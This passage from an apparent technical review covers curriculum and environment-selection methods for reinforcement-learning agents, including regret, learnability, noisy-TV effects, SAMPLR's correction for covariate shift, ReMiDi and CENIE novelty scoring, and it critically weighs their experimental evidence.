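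After 10,000 updates, TRACED's agents solved 66% of attempts at 12 unfamiliar mazes across ten seeds, compared with 54% for ACCEL, 45% for robust prioritised level replay and 23% for domain randomisation. With 20,000 updates, robust prioritised level replay reached 65% but took 32 hours, compared with 14 hours for TRACED. Domain randomisation reached 41% in about 12 hours. TRACED is therefore more efficient than domain randomisation in these mazes.

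It is less clear which part of the method is responsible. The paper appears to report the same two ablations twice, with five seeds each time. Agents trained without the prediction error solved 60% in the first table, the figure given earlier, and 40% in the second. Those trained without co-learnability solved 50% in the first and 65% in the second. These differences between apparently identical set-ups are comparable in size to the effects the ablations were meant to measure.

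The theoretical argument for adding the prediction error also has a gap. It shows that errors in the learned model can distort the regret estimate by at most a multiple of the prediction error, but then subtracts that maximum as though it were the actual distortion. If the model's errors in predicting the next state don't affect the return, adding them makes the regret estimate worse.

*TRACED* also compares its method with SFL in JaxNav with four robots. The two methods performed about equally well and both beat robust prioritised level replay, but the test used three seeds and only a fifth of the original number of updates. A better regret estimate may therefore match measured success rates without thousands of scoring runs.

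### Measuring improvement directly

Li and colleagues argue that regret is only an upper limit on what an agent can learn from an environment, and that one round of training may achieve much less. They replace it with *marginal benefit*,

μ_θ = J_θ(policy after training in θ) − J_θ(policy before training in θ).

A teacher network receives this difference as its reward for generating θ. Apart from chance variation, the marginal benefit is zero for an impossible maze, a coin flip and a mastered maze. It may also be close to zero for a maze the robot could eventually learn, if one round produces little progress. As with other measures of learning progress, estimating it takes enough episodes to separate improvement from luck.

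With five seeds, the method generally did better than PAIRED and domain randomisation on walking and car-racing tasks. In mazes, a version that also favoured diverse levels scored best overall. Li and colleagues left out prioritised level replay and ACCEL, citing their high variance and need for hand-designed edits, so the results don't show whether marginal benefit is better than the strongest alternatives.

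### Learnability as a guide for a language model

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability to decide which environments a language model should build on. Its method, DiCode, trains an agent to play Craftax:

1. Find stored environments where the agent succeeds at least half the time but fails more than three-quarters of attempts at every variant made so far.
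2. Choose one of them with probability proportional to p(1 − p).
3. Give its description and the agent's results to a language model, which writes the program for a new variant. The variant may change the terrain, the starting equipment, the rules or the goal.
4. Train the agent on a mixture of new variants, stored environments and the full game.

After 2 billion steps, the average return in new worlds was 48.6 across eight seeds. The best baseline, an agent trained in a new random world every episode, reached 41.6. Neither SFL nor prioritised level replay did better than that baseline. One reason may be that they could choose only among terrain layouts, while the difficulty of Craftax comes largely from the long chain of tools and skills the agent needs. SFL also made fewer updates, because its scoring runs counted towards the 2 billion steps.

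When the method chose parent environments at random, the return was 46.4, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing parents by learnability. Learnability mattered much more for the hardest skills. The agent defeated one late-game enemy in 14.7% of episodes when the method chose parents by learnability, and in 0.6% when it chose them at random. When the language model could set new goals but not change the worlds, the return was only 42.8.

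The paper acknowledges that learnability would keep selecting an environment like C in the example, where the success rate stays near one half indefinitely because of chance. It suggests adding a measure of learning progress, which would be close to zero in such an environment if the algorithm averaged over enough episodes.

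## When uncertainty selects the wrong environments

Selecting mazes by learnability keeps picking those decided by a coin flip. Selecting by ensemble disagreement should eventually stop picking them, but the agent may waste many episodes first. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate can do harm, because selection also changes how often the agent meets rare events and which kinds of environment it stops seeing.

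### Chance outcomes that look like ignorance

The classic version of this failure is the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for finding unpredictable observations can get stuck in front of a screen of static, because static is always unpredictable, even though the agent learns nothing from it (Hou, An and Du, 2025, *Beyond Noisy-TVs*).

How serious this is depends on the score and on where the noise is. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that total predictive variance still works as a guide if every state is equally noisy, because the noise then adds the same amount to each state's variance. If some states are noisier than others, a state may have high variance only because it is noisy, even though the model has learned its dynamics well.

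The effect of random outcomes on ensemble disagreement shrinks only gradually as episodes accumulate. Suppose each member of an ensemble estimates the agent's success rate p in a maze from its own resampled set of n episodes. The standard deviation across members is then about √(p(1−p)/n). After 100 episodes, this is 0.05 for the coin-flip maze and 0.014 for a maze that the agent solves 98% of the time. If the agent already does as well as possible in both, it has nothing left to learn from either, but the coin-flip maze still has 3.6 times the score. The coin-flip maze would need about 13 times as many episodes as the other maze to bring its score down to the same level.

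Hou and colleagues measured the effect on exploration in a single environment, a car in a valley. They added an action that freezes the car and replaces its observation with random numbers. Without this action, an agent exploring by ensemble disagreement visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed, the best result of the seven methods they tested. Adding the action reduced its coverage to 61%.

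One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a network predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error. The agent's exploration reward is the squared error minus a multiple of that predicted variance, so static no longer attracts the agent once the network has learned how noisy it is.

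Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress. A second network learns how large the model's error was before its latest update, and the reward is

predicted error before the update − actual error after it,

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. For static the two are equal on average, so the reward is near zero. In a test with images of digits, where one digit always led to the same image and another led to a random one, this reward faded for both after about 150 steps. Subtracting the predicted variance took about 400 steps, and until then it favoured the random images.

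In the valley, adding the noise reduced coverage with learning progress only from 77% to 67%, a much smaller drop than with disagreement. But under noise the two methods differed by just 6 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points across five runs. Without noise, disagreement was clearly better, so a developer who knows that a simulator has little randomness has no strong reason to stop using disagreement.

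### Learning the wrong odds

Suppose a self-driving car trains on roads that sometimes have black ice, which it can't see. Ice is rare on real roads, but a selector that favours difficult roads may make it common in training. The car could then learn to drive slowly everywhere. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, meaning that the selector makes the distribution of environments in training differ from the one in deployment.

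The shift matters only for facts the agent can't observe. Let τ be everything the agent has seen so far in the episode. The value of policy π in deployment is

V(π | τ) = Σ_θ P_real(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ),

where P_real(θ | τ) is the probability of setting θ given what the agent has seen. Training with a selector replaces P_real with P_train. If τ already reveals θ, both probabilities are 1 for the true setting and the value is unchanged. If it doesn't, the policy that is best in training may not be the best in deployment.

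In the paper's test task, an agent crosses several rooms and then has to eat either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple is worth 3, a correct banana 10, and a wrong choice nothing. In deployment, the apple is correct 70% of the time.

| How often the apple is correct | Return from always eating the apple | Return from always eating the banana | Better choice |
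|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (deployment) | 2.1 | 3.0 | Banana |
| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 | Equal |
| 90% (a possible result of selection) | 2.7 | 1.0 | Apple |

An agent trained at 90% learns to eat the apple and earns 2.7 per episode, so nothing looks wrong during training. In deployment it earns 2.1, 30% less than it could have.

Selecting by regret can distort the odds in this way. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so the selector favours apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 in banana levels, and the selector favours those instead. In the experiment, the odds under robust prioritised level replay swung back and forth, and its agents did worst of all. Selecting by disagreement could cause the same harm if the critics disagreed more about one kind of level, because the harm comes from the changed frequencies,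 whatever caused the change.

### SAMPLR's correction

The paper's remedy, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the selector choose which situations the agent gets into but uses the real odds to decide what happens next. It works as follows:

1. Choose a stored level with high estimated regret, as in robust prioritised level replay.
2. At each step, let the agent choose an action from what it observes in that level.
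3. Use the real odds and the agent's observations so far to calculate the probability of each possible value of the hidden facts, such as where the ice is. Draw one value.
4. Set a second simulator to the same physical state, but with the drawn value. Take the agent's action there, and record the reward and next state.
5. Train the agent on these recorded outcomes, while the episode itself continues in the chosen level.

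The car may therefore spend much of its training on icy roads, but what it learns about the next stretch of road reflects how likely ice really is. The paper proves that if training reaches an equilibrium, the policy is close to the best possible one on every level that can occur in deployment, including rare ones. Ordinary training on the real distribution guarantees near-optimal performance only on average across levels.

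The main experiment put black ice on Formula One circuits in a driving simulator. The car can't accelerate or brake on ice. In the real distribution, about 6% of track tiles are icy on average. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

| Icy tiles | Domain randomisation | Robust prioritised level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
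| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Robust replay did worst in every row because its agents had trained on too little ice, not because they had become too cautious. Returns are higher on clear tracks, and estimated regret grows with returns, so the selector selected clear tracks more often. This makes the direction of the shift hard to predict from intuition about which environments are difficult.

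With *naive grounding*, in the fourth column, the selector still chooses the shape of the track but no longer controls the hidden facts. The simulator places the ice at random, at its real frequency. This did as well as SAMPLR on the real distribution. SAMPLR's advantage was statistically significant only at 40% ice and above, and under the real distribution fewer than one track in 2,000 is that icy. Whether that advantage justifies using SAMPLR depends on how bad a crash would be.

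### The cost of resets, and cheaper corrections

SAMPLR resets the second simulator at every time step, so Jang and colleagues estimated that it would need 104 days with their building simulator. Their own method resets the simulator once per simulated year, which takes about 17 minutes in total. They trained and evaluated each agent in 12 hours.

This objection applies to SAMPLR only when the simulator is slow to start. The correction may also have been unnecessary in building control, because the agent observes the weather and so could see most of what the selector changed.

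SAMPLR also requires that the developer know the real odds and that the selector never reduce the frequency of a real setting to zero. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) note in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that selectors based on regret can violate the second requirement. The driving experiment used an exact copy of the simulator and exact probabilities for the ice, so its results are close to a best case.

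Naive grounding requires nothing extra and is the obvious first thing to try. It was enough in the fruit task, where the hidden fact affects only the final reward. Agents trained with it still practised on more and more rooms, and they solved more complex layouts than agents trained by domain randomisation.

Another option, which adds little computation, is to keep the selected levels but weight each episode to correct for how much the selector has changed its frequency. If apples are correct in 90% of training levels instead of 70%, each apple episode gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and each banana episode a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. The weighted averages then match deployment without any resets. However, the updates become noisier, in this case roughly as noisy as if the agent had run 31% fewer episodes. An older method called OFFER used such weights for a single environment, but *Grounding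 Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* didn't test them.

### Environments that could never occur

An agent is usually most uncertain about conditions it has never encountered, and some of those conditions are impossible. Jang and colleagues warn that maximising uncertainty can produce unrealistic weather that is useless for training. The simplest protection is to set a minimum and maximum for each parameter, as in ActivePLR.

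Limits on parameters exclude less than they seem to, because they apply to each parameter separately and so allow odd combinations. With five parameters, as in the building study, only 3% of uniform random draws have all five in the middle half of their ranges. The other 97% have at least one fairly extreme value. This could be part of why domain randomisation did so badly in that study.

The distance penalty in ActivePLR handles combinations of extremes better, because each extreme value adds to the distance. But it needs a single reference point, and it treats deviations in every direction alike. A hot, sunny year and an equally hot, dark one may be the same distance from normal weather, though only the first is plausible. A penalty based on how often each combination appears in recorded weather would distinguish the two, if the developer has enough records. It would also allow for several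 different normal climates.

Mixing in random draws guarantees that the agent keeps seeing ordinary environments, provided that the draws come from realistic conditions and not from the same overly wide range. It doesn't stop the selector from choosing absurd ones. If 20% of episodes are realistic draws, every real condition appears in training at least a fifth as often as it should.

But that isn't enough to correct the odds of hidden facts. In the fruit example, making 20% of the episodes realistic would lower the frequency of apple levels from 90% to 86%, which is still above the 77% at which the best choice changes. About two-thirds of all episodes would have to be realistic before the agent learned to eat the banana.

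### Regret that the agent can't reduce

Beukman and colleagues studied how environments with irreducible regret, such as the two identical-looking mazes described earlier, get selected instead of useful ones. Their mazes are T-shaped and a guess earns +1 or −1, so regret stays at 1. The ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so regret in them can't exceed 0.9 even if the agent always fails. A selector that maximises regret therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes.

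Their lever game is more extreme. One of 64 levers is correct, and the selector decides whether the agent can see which. The correct lever earns +1 and a wrong one −1 in visible levels, compared with +10 and −10 in hidden ones. An agent that guesses everywhere has a regret of about 2 in visible levels, where it could learn to choose correctly every time, and about 20 in hidden levels, where it can't improve. Robust replay trained its agents almost entirely on hidden levels. They succeeded there about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible rate, but failed on visible levels.

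The proposed remedy, ReMiDi (refining minimax regret distributions), trains in rounds. The first round uses ordinary regret-based selection. In the next, the selector can't choose levels that look to the agent exactly like those from the first round, and training doesn't change the agent's behaviour in situations those earlier levels can produce. Each further round excludes more levels. Beukman and colleagues proved that later rounds never raise the worst-case regret reached in the first, and that each new round lowers or maintains the worst regret among the remaining levels.

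ReMiDi's agents solved every visible-lever level. In a walking task, the selector could also choose levels in which the robot had to guess an arbitrary action. Average returns for four simulated robots ranged from 193 to 344 with ReMiDi and from −50 to 126 with robust replay.

These experiments show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it does. Beukman and colleagues designed them to contain irreducible regret and gave every method exact regret scores. They say the problem has rarely been serious in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate for methods to get stuck this way. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations each level can produce, which is impractical in a complex simulator.

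Selecting by disagreement is less vulnerable to this problem. Critics can learn that guessing among hidden levers earns −9.7 on average, and once they agree on that, disagreement stops favouring the hidden levels. Reaching agreement would take longer than on the visible levels because the rewards are ten times as large, which makes the returns noisier.

A level can also keep a high score because the agent has lost some of its ability to learn. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex version, prioritised level replay kept giving high priority to levels with low success rates and low learnability. Meanwhile, the agent's network weights grew, and its critic got worse at ranking situations by their eventual return.

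Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed the agent but kept the selection rule. They limited the size of the weights and had the critic predict probabilities for ranges of returns instead of a single number. Success rates rose, and the scores of the replayed levels fell. This suggests that poor selection may be partly due to a failing learner. That isn't the whole explanation, since the learnability of the chosen levels rose in the medium version but fell late in training in the most complex one. They don't claim to have found the cause, or to have shown that the regret was irreducible. An ensemble of critics could deteriorate in a similar way, though they didn't test one.

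### Forgetting

An agent can forget environments that the selector has stopped choosing, and storing old levels for replay doesn't always prevent this.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained agents on small Kinetix tasks, then on medium ones, then on small ones again, without emptying the store. Throughout, they tested the agents on hand-designed medium tasks. When training returned to small tasks, the ordinary agent lost much of what it had gained. The agent with limited weights and the modified critic kept more of it, although both used the same replay rule. Both changes add little computation and work with any of the selection methods described so far. However, the experiment tracked only medium tasks, so it doesn't show whether the changes hurt performance on other tasks.

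### Choosing the same environment again and again

The highest-scoring environments may also be near-copies of one another, as happened when Model Predictive Task Sampling screened too many candidates. *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) warns that a store of levels chosen only for learning potential can contain similar or repeated levels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about language models that write their own training tasks. A learnability score picks out tasks of suitable difficulty but doesn't measure whether they are new, so the survey recommends also tracking near-duplicates.

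Measuring the distance between environment parameters is the easiest way to detect copies, but it can mislead. Moving a wall in a part of the maze that the robot never enters changes θ but not the robot's experience. Li and colleagues instead pick a small set of representative observations from each level and measure how similar they are to those from the other levels. If a new level is different enough, it replaces the most redundant one in the store.

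Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, compare each level with the agent's recent experience as a whole, which avoids comparing every pair of levels. Their method is called CENIE (coverage-based evaluation of novelty in environment):

1. Keep a store of recent pairs x = (state, action), discarding the oldest as new ones arrive.
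2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to them, the kind of model that ALP-GMM also uses. It gives a probability density p(x) for any pair.
3. Run the agent in a candidate level and calculate its novelty, −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t), where T is the number of steps. The score is high if the agent finds itself in situations, or takes actions, that have been rare lately.
4. Replay level i with probability α·P_novelty(i) + (1 − α)·P_regret(i), where each P comes from ranking the stored levels by that score and α sets the balance.

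Discarding old experience also helps protect against forgetting. If the robot hasn't seen a short corridor for a long time, short corridors become novel again.

Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to robust prioritised level replay and to ACCEL, with five runs of each. On a two-legged walker, adding CENIE raised the share of possible situations and actions that the agent encountered from 43.4% to 55.3% with robust replay, and from 42.5% to 47.6% with ACCEL. They calculated these percentages after reducing the data to two dimensions and dividing the result into cells, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. ACCEL alone replayed mostly easy and moderate terrain, while ACCEL with CENIE gradually brought in harder terrain. The version with CENIE did better than ACCEL alone on five of the six test terrains and equally well on the sixth.

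CENIE helped most clearly in a maze of 51 by 51 cells, much larger than any in training. Adding it to robust replay raised the success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%. Adding it to ACCEL did not help there, perhaps because ACCEL's edits already supplied some variety.

In car racing, adding novelty left the total estimated regret of the stored tracks about the same or slightly higher, even though regret now had less weight in the selection. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the critic's predictions are less reliable where the agent has little experience, so new situations also tend to have high estimated regret. If so, novelty measures something close to what ensemble disagreement is meant to measure, without requiring several networks.

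A drawback of CENIE is that, unlike critics that receive θ, it must run the agent in a level before scoring that level. Adding a novelty score to a simulator with noisy observations could also bring back the noisy-TV problem, because a wall of random static would look new every time the agent saw it.
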